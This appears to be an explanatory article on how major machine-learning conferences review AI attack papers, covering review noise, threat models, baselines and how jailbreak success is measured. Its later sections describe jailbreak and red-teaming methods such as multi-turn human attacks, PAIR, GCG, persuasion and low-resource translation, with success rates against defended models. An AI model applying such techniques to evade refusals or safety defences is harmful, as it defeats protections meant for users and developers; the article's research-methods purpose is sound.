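# How machine-learning conference review affects the rigor and risk discussion of AI attack research

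## How conferences review attack papers

An attack paper is a research paper whose main result is a way to make an AI system fail or misbehave. Some attack papers describe small changes to a photograph that cause an image classifier to mislabel it. Others deal with data poisoning, where an attacker plants faulty examples in a system's training data, or with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Attack papers also include red-teaming studies, in which researchers test a system by trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden behavior. Developers need these results to repair their systems, but people who want to exploit the flaws can read them too.

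Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Three of the most prestigious are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). At each, other researchers read the submissions without pay and advise the organizers on which to accept.

A made-up, harmless example shows what those readers have to judge. A team trains a small language model to refuse to reveal the endings of detective novels. The team then finds that a plain question gets the ending on 5 of 100 test questions, while phrasing the request as a crossword clue gets it on 70.

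Four qualities decide how much this result is worth and how safely the team can publish it: the threat model, the baselines, the strength of the claims and the discussion of misuse. The threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources, including whether the attacker can inspect the model's internals or only type into a chat window, and how many tries each question allows. The baselines are existing methods, or no attack at all, against which the team compares the new attack. The plain question is one baseline, and a fairer test would add older rewording tricks with the same number of tries. The claims should match the evidence. Seventy successes on one small model support a claim about that model, but not the claim that language models cannot keep secrets. The discussion of misuse hardly matters when the secret is a murderer's name, but it matters a good deal if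 the crossword trick also works on a commercial model that refuses to help with weapons.

### The review cycle

Authors first upload an anonymous PDF to OpenReview, the website all three conferences use for reviewing. ICML's 2026 author instructions allow eight pages of main text, while NeurIPS and ICLR allow nine. Appendices can be much longer, but reviewers don't have to read them, and ICML warns authors to put anything critical to the evaluation in the main body. Reviewers may therefore never see a threat model that appears only in an appendix. Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. But the conferences allow public preprints, so an attack can be public before any reviewer has read it.

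Each paper usually gets three to five reviews. Area chairs are senior reviewers who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision. In its 2026 instructions, ICML tells them to check that every submission has four assigned reviewers and ends up with at least three good reviews. It also asks them to avoid collecting five or more, because authors struggle to answer that many.

The ICML and NeurIPS review forms (2026) are nearly identical. Reviewers describe strengths and weaknesses, rate the paper from 1 to 4 on each of four dimensions, and give an overall score from 1 to 6. They also state whether the authors have adequately discussed limitations and potential negative social impact, which includes misuse. The guidance prompts reviewers to consider whether the evidence supports the claims. Neither form mentions threat models, so a reviewer has to notice a problem with a paper's threat model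 unprompted and raise it under soundness, which NeurIPS calls quality.

At NeurIPS, the area chair then writes an initial meta-review, a short overall assessment that explains which problems authors would have to fix for the paper to be accepted. One example in the handbook is a missing critical baseline.

Authors then reply to the reviews in a rebuttal, while reviewers can still change their scores. At NeurIPS, authors first read the reviews and draft replies that the committee cannot yet see. Everyone then discusses the paper together, and the reviewers and area chair finish the discussion where the authors can no longer see it. ICML allows one rebuttal, one follow-up from the reviewer and one last message from the authors, each of at most 5,000 characters. Neither conference accepts a revised paper during this period. NeurIPS authors may report new results in their replies, but the original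 submission remains the basis for the recommendation.

Unlike NeurIPS, ICLR lets authors replace the PDF until the public discussion closes, according to its 2027 author guidelines. An automatic comparison marks the changes, and reviewers may ignore revisions that stray far from the original. If the detective-novel team forgot a baseline, it would add the missing numbers in a comment at NeurIPS but in the paper itself at ICLR.

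After the closed discussion, the area chair recommends acceptance or rejection. A senior area chair checks that recommendations are consistent across several area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the conference, make the final decision. That decision can go against the reviewers' scores. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, the program chairs recall that area chairs argued for some papers against their reviewers and often succeeded. In other cases, area chairs found serious problems after the rebuttal that the reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected papers with high ratings. Some authors asked why they could not reply to these late objections. The program chairs answered that another round would have added weeks to a fixed timetable.

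A full review cycle takes about three months. ICML's 2026 cycle ran from 28 January to 30 April, and ICLR has scheduled its 2027 cycle from 25 September to 16 December 2026. The venues differ most in what outsiders can read during review.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the reviews before the decision | The authors and the paper's committee | The authors and the paper's committee | Anyone |
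| Can authors revise the paper while responding? | No | No | Yes |
| Closing discussion between reviewers and area chair | Hidden from authors | Hidden from authors | Hidden from authors |
| Accepted papers | Reviews and author discussion become public | Reviews, author discussion and the original submission become public | Paper and reviews stay public |
| Rejected papers | Public only if the authors opt in | Reviews public only if the authors opt in | Paper and reviews stay public, with authors' names |

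ICLR also keeps withdrawn papers online with their authors' names and will not delete them after the submission deadline. Submitting an attack there therefore makes it permanently public, whether or not the conference accepts it.

### What the acceptance rate counts

ICLR published a retrospective on its 2026 cycle that gives a sense of the scale. The conference received 19,525 valid submissions, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, and 5,355 papers got in. Dividing acceptances by submissions gives 27.4%, the rate ICLR quotes. But authors withdrew 5,042 of those papers before a decision, and the organizers desk-rejected another 779, which means they threw them out for violations of the rules. Of the 13,763 papers that did reach an accept-or-reject decision, ICLR accepted 38.9%. (The published categories add up to 59 more than the total, so a few papers probably appear in two of them.)

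Which percentage to use depends on the question. The first is roughly the chance of acceptance for an author deciding whether to submit. The second covers only papers whose authors stayed in after seeing the reviews, and these are not a random sample of submissions. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found that at ICLR 2025 authors withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of papers but only 0.5% of the highest-scoring tenth. A study of decided papers alone therefore leaves out a large share of the weakest submissions.

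The 76,139 reviews average 3.9 per submission. Dividing them by the number of decided papers alone would give 5.5, which is too high because withdrawn papers also received reviews.

These figures cover every topic from learning theory to robotics, and ICLR does not report a separate acceptance rate for attack papers. Neither does NeurIPS, which accepted 24.5% of 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025.

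The load on reviewers is rising quickly. ICLR (2026) reports 11,603 submissions for the previous year, and Arbuzov and colleagues count 40,458 papers with public ratings in the 2027 cycle. Those papers had about 3.1 reviews each by early November.

### Whose reviews the public can read

Of the three conferences, only ICLR routinely publishes reviews of rejected papers, which show why reviewers turn papers down. NeurIPS publishes them only if authors opt in within two weeks of the decision. Authors may decline for fear that a known rejection will count against the paper at its next venue. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), which surveyed 2,385 researchers, found concern about this resubmission bias.

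The public records of NeurIPS and ICML consist of accepted papers plus the rejected ones their authors chose to reveal. Because this sample depends on the outcome of review, it can mislead badly. The complaints that appear often in it are those that do not usually lead to rejection. Suppose NeurIPS reviewers rejected nearly every attack paper without a clear threat model. Almost all the attack papers in the public record would then have one, and few of their reviews would complain about a missing one. A researcher reading those reviews might conclude that reviewers do not care about threat models, when in fact they had strictly required them.

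Researchers study rejected papers through ICLR because other venues' records are often hidden or incomplete. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) excluded venues that hide rejections, since it could not have tested rejected papers there. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) uses 28,358 ICLR submissions because many NeurIPS records lacked final decisions or meta-reviews. Most evidence about rejection therefore comes from the one venue where reviews are public from the start and authors can rewrite their papers during review. It is unclear whether these findings apply to NeurIPS and ICML.

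Both studies also left out withdrawn papers, which can change a result. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how often two committees of two reviewers each would disagree about the same paper. The estimate rose by 0.62 percentage points a year among papers that received a decision, but by only 0.21 points a year when withdrawn papers were included, which is statistically indistinguishable from no rise.

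The public ratings in Huang's data are final scores, which reviewers may have changed after reading the other reviews and the authors' responses. After a leak of participants' identities, ICLR reset every 2026 score to its value before the rebuttal, so that year's scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones.

### Sending the same paper to two committees

NeurIPS has twice run an experiment to measure how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 25.9%.

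Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the test as program chairs of NeurIPS 2021. They picked 10% of submissions at random and assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then split these people at random into two committees, each with its own copy of the paper and a different senior area chair. The committees did not know about the experiment. Submitting authors learned of it just before the reviews came out and were told to answer each set independently. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee recommended accepting it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw.

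When the first reviews appeared, 882 duplicated papers were still under review. The two committees reached conflicting decisions on 203 of them, or 23.0%. The committees accepted 22.7% of these papers on average. If each had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the actual disagreement rate was about a third lower than chance. The 23.0% may understate disagreement because it counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as cases of agreement. Without them, the rate is 203 out of 764, or 26.6%.

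Acceptances look less consistent than the overall rate suggests. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 papers were on both lists. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, as in the 2014 experiment. Rejections were more consistent, since a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other.

Much of this disagreement was over papers that could reasonably have been either accepted or rejected. Area chairs marked some of their decisions as ones they would not mind seeing changed, and counting those as agreement lowers the conflict rate to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. In some of the conflicting cases, one committee found a significant problem that the other missed, such as close prior work, an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw. Testing an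 attack only against a weak baseline would be a methodological flaw. The committees agreed even less on which papers needed an ethics review. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers.

For 50 papers, the authors commented only on the copy with the higher scores. This may have distorted the result somewhat by pushing the two decisions further apart than honest rebuttals on both copies would have.

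The 2021 result does not suggest that growth had made NeurIPS decisions more random. Huang puts the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate at 19.2% to 32.6% for 2014 and 20.2% to 25.8% for 2021, so the 2021 interval falls within the 2014 one. The evidence for ICLR comes from statistical models, and the results depend on which scores the models use. Huang uses final scores, estimates disagreement of 20% to 25% between committees, and finds no robust trend through 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues use first-round ratings and find a decline. In their simulation, rerunning the 2023 conference with new reviewers would reproduce 56% of the accepted list, while rerunning the 2027 conference would reproduce only 47%. They attribute most of the latest year's drop in selection quality to fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. They also find that the noise in final ratings stayed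 roughly flat from 2018 to 2025, so the two analyses conflict less than their titles might suggest.

### What noise does to incentives

Noise on this scale matters for rigor because it changes how much careful work improves a paper's chance of acceptance. Suppose the detective-novel team is considering two more weeks of experiments with stronger baselines, and cares only about getting in. The experiments are worth running if the increase in the chance of acceptance, multiplied by the value of acceptance to the team, exceeds the value of the two weeks. That increase depends on how likely the assigned reviewers are to notice weak baselines, and how much the paper's chances suffer if they do. To use made-up numbers, if half of all committees would notice, and noticing lowers a paper's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points, the extra experiments raise it by 10 points on average. Any randomness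 in who notices, or in how heavily they weigh the problem, reduces that gain.

In the ICLR 2027 simulation, a paper's chance of acceptance rose slowly with its quality. A paper at the quality cutoff, around the 68th percentile, was accepted about 40% of the time, and a paper in the top tenth about 75% of the time. That gain of about 35 percentage points requires a very large improvement relative to the competition, which a few added baselines will not usually produce.

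Authors still have a reason to improve their papers when reviewing is noisy. If reviewing were perfectly accurate, a modest improvement would help only papers near the acceptance cutoff. With noise, it helps many more papers, but helps each one less. The weakest submissions are still mostly rejected. Authors also still have an incentive to satisfy tastes that reviewers share, however random the rest of the process is. If nearly all reviewers are impressed by a high success rate, authors have a steady reason to pursue one, even if that means using a less realistic threat model.

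The size of these effects for attack papers is unknown. Neither NeurIPS experiment reported results for attack papers separately, and neither measured how reliably reviewers catch a specific fault such as an unfair comparison.

### Selecting, changing and anticipating

Suppose attack papers at a conference are more likely to state how many tries the attacker gets than attack papers that exist only as preprints. Review could have caused the difference in three ways. Reviewers may have rejected papers that left the number out, they may have asked for the number and authors added it, or authors may have expected the question and included the number before submitting. ICLR's organizers have all three in mind. In a post on the 2027 submission policies, they describe the main job of reviewing as separating signal from noise. They add that review should encourage people to make their findings robust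 before presenting them, and should give the community a way to point out and address remaining faults.

People easily mistake these effects for one another, and each needs its own kind of evidence. To measure selecting, a researcher has to compare accepted and rejected papers as first submitted, which in practice means using ICLR. To measure changing, a researcher has to compare the submitted and final versions of the same paper. ICML now publishes both versions of each accepted paper, which makes this feasible, although authors might have made some of the same revisions without reviewers. Anticipating is the hardest to observe because it happens before review begins and so leaves no trace in the review record. The best opportunity to measure it is probably a rule change. If one conference starts to require a statement on misuse and another does not, a researcher can compare papers at both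 venues from before and after the change.

Noise in reviews directly harms the selection of papers. It has less effect on how review changes papers, because a reviewer who asks for a missing baseline may well get it even when the final decision is nearly random, though a different reviewer might never have asked.

Anticipating objections depends on what authors believe about their reviewers, and those beliefs can be far from accurate. Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed NeurIPS 2021 authors, whose median estimate of their own paper's chance of acceptance was about 70%. The conference accepted roughly a quarter of submissions that year. Authors that confident may see little need to address objections in advance, though some may be confident because they think they already have.

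## Stating the threat model

The threat model usually takes up a few paragraphs near the start of an attack paper. It determines which comparisons are fair and who, if anyone, should worry about the results, so more experiments rarely fix a bad threat model.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) lists the four elements that machine-learning security researchers normally describe: the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The strategy is the attack itself, and the other three are assumptions about the attacker. Capabilities are easier to check when authors split them into access, attempt budget and permitted inputs.

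A goal is usable if two people reading the same output would agree on whether the attacker reached it. The detective-novel team could say the attacker wants the true ending of a particular novel. A reply that names the wrong murderer then counts as a failure, even though the model did not refuse.

A threat model covers what the attacker knows about every part of the system, not only the machine-learning model. A company may filter incoming messages, and an attacker who has studied the model for months may know nothing about the filter. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend stating, for each component, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero.

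Access means what the attacker can do to the system and what the system returns. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) specifies it exactly. Its attackers type into a chat window, read the replies, and can choose between three temperature settings, which control how random the replies are. They cannot see the model's internals or the probabilities it assigns to words, edit its earlier replies, or write the opening words of its next one.

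The attempt budget is hard to state because queries, computing time and human effort do not convert neatly into one another. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 competition in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fully succeeded, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used the fewest queries, but they were two people who finished on the last of 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners held back to see how others were doing, so 42 days overstates their effort. The 9,982 queries probably came from a script and took little work. A good budget therefore gives human time as well as queries, and specifies whether it includes attempts made while developing the attack.

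Finally, authors have to say which inputs the attacker may use. For images, researchers usually require the altered picture to stay close to the original. Let x be the original as a list of pixel values, x′ the altered version and y the correct label. The attacker succeeds if the classifier f gives f(x′) ≠ y while |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, where ε is a small number the researchers choose. This rule is precise and easy to enforce, but it is unclear whether any real attacker would obey it. Text has no equally precise measure of closeness. Authors might require readable sentences, since an operator could filter out strings of random characters.

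### From "black-box" to a testable statement

Many papers reduce all of this to a label. "White-box" roughly means that the attacker can see inside the model, and "black-box" that the attacker cannot. Apruzzese and colleagues collected definitions from published papers and found that they conflict. For Co and colleagues, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the target model and has no substitute training data. Suya and colleagues give their black-box attacker ready-made models that do the same job as the target. They also write, in a single sentence, that this attacker has no "access to the target model" but does have "API access" to it, meaning that the attacker can send it queries through software. Authors also disagree about whether a "white-box" attacker knows the training data.

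Suppose the detective-novel team writes only that it considers a black-box attacker. That description fits two different methods, so one reader will assume that the team found the crossword trick by typing questions into the target model, while another will assume that it worked the trick out on a similar model of its own and gave the target only finished prompts.

A testable version needs a few more sentences. The attacker wants the ending of a particular novel and succeeds only if the reply names the right culprit. The attacker knows that the developers trained the model to refuse, but has neither their training examples nor a copy of the model, and can reach it only through a public chat window that returns only text. The attacker may send up to 500 messages about other novels to work out a method, then up to ten messages within half an hour for each test novel. Each message must be in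 readable English and must not already contain the ending.

| Threat model | Experiments it justifies | Experiments that need a different threat model |
|---|---|---|
| "A black-box attacker" | Almost anything that leaves the model's internals alone, from one message per novel to many thousands | Only tests that read or change the internals |
| Chat window, text replies, 500 practice messages, ten messages per novel | Crossword clues against the plain question and older rewording tricks, with ten messages for each method | Searches that need word probabilities or thousands of messages per novel |
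| Full access to the model's internals | Automated search that uses the internals to find how much the refusal training can withstand | Tests of what a member of the public could do |

The vague version rules out so little that a reader cannot interpret the team's 70 successes out of 100, which might have taken one message per novel or a thousand. With the second version, the company that runs the chat window knows which attack to defend against, and another team can try to beat that result under the same conditions.

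### How the rules became controversial

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected to the rule that attackers may make only tiny changes to an image's pixels. They argued that researchers had built a large literature on such changes without showing which real attackers would have to obey that limit. Someone who wants to get a forbidden photograph past a filter, for example, can crop it or use a different photograph.

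A year later, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses. It tells researchers to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and to test against an attacker who knows the defense and adapts to it. They were concerned that many defenses had held up only against attackers who didn't take them into account. Attackers often use gradients, which are calculations of how to change an input to push the model's output in a chosen direction. Athalye and colleagues had already shown that most of the image defenses they examined worked by making gradients useless, and that attackers could get around this with little effort.

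Following both pieces of advice takes care because the strongest attacker is often implausible. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers apply a double standard by expecting a defense to survive an attacker with unlimited queries and full knowledge, while letting attack papers assume whatever access the attack needs.

Their main example is a paper from USENIX Security 2023, a leading security conference. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to open a patient's record without alerting a model that looks for suspicious access. In the threat model, this person has full access to the detection model, which hospital staff would not normally have, and knows all or part of the hospital's access log. With the complete log, the attacker hid the target request 77% of the time and the requests made to cover it 100% of the time. With partial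 knowledge, those rates fell to 70% and 25%.

Even the assumption of partial knowledge was generous to the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues define it as 30% of a week's log, or 24,749 requests, and estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would account for about 140 requests a week. The comparison is rough, since a doctor may open one patient's record several times and can also watch colleagues. But the gap is more than a hundredfold, so the point holds even if the estimate is far off.

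The case shows that a paper with a weak threat model can pass review at a good venue, but not that reviewers are generally easier on attacks than on defenses. Eykholt and colleagues call the paper representative, but supporting that claim would require review scores or comments for both attack and defense papers.

### Research attackers and real ones

Apruzzese and colleagues offer broader evidence from all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defenses against them, that appeared at four top security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 24 were about defenses. For each paper, they recorded the type of model, the data, whether the experiments used a real system, and whether the authors considered costs.

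Of the 88 papers, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% ran their evaluations on images. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% experimented on real systems. While 27% did not mention costs, 57% tried to measure them, though often without counting human time and expertise.

These percentages describe papers accepted at security conferences before the wave of jailbreak research. They may not hold for NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and they don't cover rejected papers. Apruzzese and colleagues are concerned about what the literature as a whole misses, and they note that a high share of image experiments is not a fault in any single paper.

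Researchers went through the logs of a commercial phishing detector to see what real attackers do. In July 2022, the detector had flagged 9,174 web pages as uncertain cases for people to check. Two of the researchers worked through 4,600 of these pages and stopped once they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The tricks were simple. Attackers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. The researchers found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, though they could not rule it out.

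The sample leaves out the most successful attacks, however attackers made them, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have come up as uncertain. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

### The case for laboratory attackers

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, also want threat models closer to practice. But they treat that as separate from studying models' abilities and limits under what they call a "lab" threat model, work they also consider valuable.

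Most of their argument is about what companies should do. Suppose that a company's ordinary model has accuracy A, that a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and that a robust model, built to resist attacks, is less accurate by z. Suppose also that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong no more often than other inputs. If all errors cost the same and training the robust model costs nothing extra, the company benefits from using it only when z is smaller than A × p. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, z would have to be less than 0.95 percentage points.

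The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, the same algebra gives a break-even loss of about 48 points. A laboratory attack does not measure how often real attacks will occur or what they will cost, so it cannot determine whether a company should act.

An attack that requires more access than a chat user has can reveal a limit of the model. If a model withstands an attacker who can do everything a chat user can and more, chat users should fail too. This is why Li and colleagues tested two attacks that use the model's internals, although their own threat model gives the attacker only a chat window. They reason that defenses for critical applications should be tested against stronger threats than they face in deployment.

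The inference holds only if the powerful attacker also searches well, since a defense may survive full-access attacks because those attacks were poor. Their results show how badly the inference can fail. They counted a request as broken if any of six automated attacks broke it, including the two with full access. People with only a chat window beat this combined score by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on three defended models. The people could hold a conversation while the automated attacks got a single message, so more access had not made the automated attackers stronger overall.

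A successful full-access attack reveals a real weakness, but outsiders may be unable to exploit it. Sometimes that distinction matters little. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Song and Mittal, who found a much smaller gap between white-box and black-box attacks than earlier estimates had suggested. Full access is also the realistic assumption when anyone can download the model.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers may assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. They also warn against the opposite extreme, since an attacker who knows almost nothing is unlikely to carry out an elaborate attack when a simpler one would work. The remaining disagreement is largely over how much a laboratory result should influence people who run real systems.

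### What reviewers have to go on

The NeurIPS and ICML review forms reflect none of this debate. The evidence for ICLR is less direct. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) condenses thirteen reviewing guides, including ICLR's 2026 guide and a major security conference's call for papers, into ten criteria. None of the ten concerns threat models. Such a coarse summary could omit a brief mention of threat models, but it suggests that they are not a separate criterion.

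Wang and colleagues also sort the criteria by how reliably reviewers can judge them. Reviewers can check from the manuscript whether authors have reported something, but whether a method is adequate depends on the standards of the field and the reviewer's expertise. A rule that every attack paper state its attempt budget would therefore be much easier to enforce than a rule that the budget be sensible.

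### Reviews of a jailbreak paper

In one public case, reviewers liked the threat model of a paper by Li and colleagues, but ICLR 2025 rejected the paper with final ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Li and colleagues had hired experienced red teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Up to three people worked on each of 240 harmful requests, each spending at most 30 minutes. The work was also presented as a talk at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on red teaming.

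Wang and colleagues reproduce all four reviews. They picked the paper because it was borderline and its reviewers disagreed, so it is not a typical submission. The reviewer who gave the 3 named the realistic setting as the paper's main strength and wrote that "a realistic threat model can always give a better idea about the robustness". The same reviewer rated the contribution poor. The complaints included that the researchers tested only one base model and left out some automated attacks, and that people and programs worked with different budgets.

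The threat model does not justify testing only one base model, which one reviewer criticized. Anyone with a chat window can attack any chatbot, so the paper presumably tested only one because expert labor is expensive. Another reviewer, who gave the paper a 6, also asked for more models.

The threat model strengthens the reviewer's case on automated attacks. One of the missing methods was Crescendo, an automated attack that works over several turns of conversation. Li and colleagues call it closely related to their threat model and explain that they left it out because its creators had not yet released the code. The reason is fair, but the six automated attacks they ran all work in a single turn. A second reviewer who gave a 6 also asked for more automated attacks.

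The reviewer who gave the 8 made the most precise criticism of the comparison. The human attacks differed from the automated ones both in being written by people and in being able to run over several turns. Li and colleagues found that 91.62% of the successful attacks on the harmful requests took more than one turn. But people often keep talking when they can, and some might have succeeded with a single message if limited to one. Restricting a group of red teamers to one turn would have separated the effect of human authorship from the effect of multiple turns.

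Assessments differed on whether a clear threat model excuses such an unequal comparison. Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.1 assess the harshest review, and it called the complaint about budgets misplaced because the authors had deliberately defined a setting with multi-turn human attackers. Wang and colleagues also recruited four people to rate the paper from an AI-written critique, and three of them held the unequal comparison against it. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the critique had already made the point.

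Both sides are right about different claims. The threat model used by Li and colleagues fully supports the claim that these defenses fail against experts with a chat window and half an hour per attempt, and they hardly needed the automated attacks to show this. They did not test whether conversation is what defeats the defenses, which would have required people limited to one message.

It is unclear what peer review changed. Li and colleagues first posted their preprint in August 2024, before the reviews, and Wang and colleagues do not reproduce the authors' replies or the area chair's reasons. The rejection therefore cannot be attributed to the threat model or to any one complaint.

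### Signs that the threat model came after the results

Authors often adjust a threat model once early experiments show what is feasible, and this is harmless if they say so. Li and colleagues did so openly in a second experiment, in which red teamers tried to recover biological knowledge that developers had trained a model to forget. Few of the red teamers had a background in the subject, and they struggled to succeed within the 30-minute limit. The researchers dropped the limit, ended the experiment after 240 total hours of work, and told readers not to compare its success rate with the earlier experiment's.

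Undisclosed adjustments are harder to spot. One clue is an assumption that helps the new method but doesn't fit any identifiable attacker, such as access to word probabilities when the paper names no product that offers them. Another is an unusual limit on the attacker, such as 37 messages. In that case, a reader should look for results at 20 and 100 messages, and check whether a competing method overtakes the new one just above the limit.

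Late justifications are another clue. The hospital paper defended full access by noting that attackers can sometimes infer a model's internals from its answers. But it did not require its attacker, a nurse or doctor, to do this, and the queries might well have alerted the hospital. When an attack depends on an earlier step, a reader should check whether the researchers carried out that step or only cited someone who had.

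Reporting failed attacks reassures readers. Apruzzese and colleagues praise Barradas and colleagues, who first tested their traffic-analysis system against attackers unaware that it existed. Barradas and colleagues reported that these attackers failed, then gave them more knowledge and capability. If a paper reports only the attacker who succeeded, readers cannot tell whether weaker attackers failed or were never tested.

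The public record at ICLR or ICML sometimes lets a reader compare the submitted and final versions of a paper. If the attempt budget or the permitted inputs changed, the reader can check whether the headline success rate also changed and whether the authors explained why.

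## Choosing baselines and measuring success

Once a team has settled on a threat model, it has to choose what to compare its attack with and how to count successes. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack worked. ASR depends heavily on how many attempts the team allowed per request and on who or what judged the responses.

### What the percentage counts

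Suppose a team has n test requests and may try each one up to K times. After every attempt, a judge J looks at the request qᵢ and the response rᵢₜ and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The judge can be a person, a simple rule or another language model. A common version of the ASR counts a request as broken if any of its attempts succeeded:

ASR = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₜ≤ₖ J(qᵢ, rᵢₜ)

This is a share of requests, not attempts, so an attack that nearly always fails can still score close to 100% given enough tries at each request. If attempts on a request are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.01, that chance rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for 90 and 98% for 400, though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

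Real requests differ in difficulty, which lowers the share that repeated attempts break. If half the requests can never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average chance per attempt is still 1%, but ninety attempts per request break only 42% of requests. The formula also fails for attacks that learn from their earlier attempts. A team therefore has to run all ninety attempts because it cannot calculate a ninety-attempt score from a one-attempt score.

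The same problem affects baselines. Suppose the detective-novel team sent the plain question once per novel and got 5 endings out of 100, but sent crossword clues up to ten times per novel and got 70. If every novel had a 5% chance of leaking per message, ten plain questions per novel would have got about 40 endings. If five novels always leaked and the rest never did, they would still have got 5. With equal attempts, the crossword trick's advantage is therefore between 30 and 65 percentage points, and the team can find out where in that range by sending nine more plain questions per novel.

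Small test sets add sampling error. The standard error of an ASR measured on n requests is √(ASR × (1 − ASR)/n). With 50 requests and an ASR of 50%, that is 7.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%. Two attacks that both score near 50%, each on its own 50 requests, have to differ by about 20 points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Testing both on the same requests usually helps, because a request that is hard for one attack is often hard for the other. Even a score of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. These intervals account only for which requests ended up in the test set, not for variation between runs of the attack or mistakes by the judge.

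### How much the judge matters

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreak methods against Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, three small models that anyone can download. They used the same 50 harmful requests from the popular AdvBench set throughout and scored the results with three judges.

The first judge was keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. The third was Qwen3-30B, a larger language model, following the scoring instructions from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark. A refusal scores 0. Any other response gets ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, and its score is (s + c − 2)/8. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

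The table pools the three target models, so each percentage is out of 150 cases.

| Attack | Responses allowed per request | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Rephrasing by another model (PAIR) | Up to 9 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | Up to 25 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
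| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 1, after a search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 1, after a search | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example answers in the prompt (ICA) | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translating requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, ranks first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the final Vicuna responses to see why, and found that 31 of the 50 just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or giving any help.

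Keyword matching also seems to miss some successful attacks. On Vicuna, persuasion scored 92% under keyword matching and 100% under Qwen3-30B, apparently because some responses included a refusal phrase but helped anyway. The classifier was stricter than Qwen3-30B on nested fiction, where it counted no successes, but more lenient on translation, where it counted far more successes than Qwen3-30B did.

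Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so the experiment cannot show which judge was right overall. The judges also did not always rate the same responses. When an attack produced several, a separate model picked one for the classifier to rate, while Qwen3-30B rated them all and its highest score counted. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so persuasion's first place under that judge is a little suspect. The researchers ran everything once, on small models that are old or weak by current standards. These limitations do not come close to explaining a 93-point gap, but the closer rankings could easily change in a second run.

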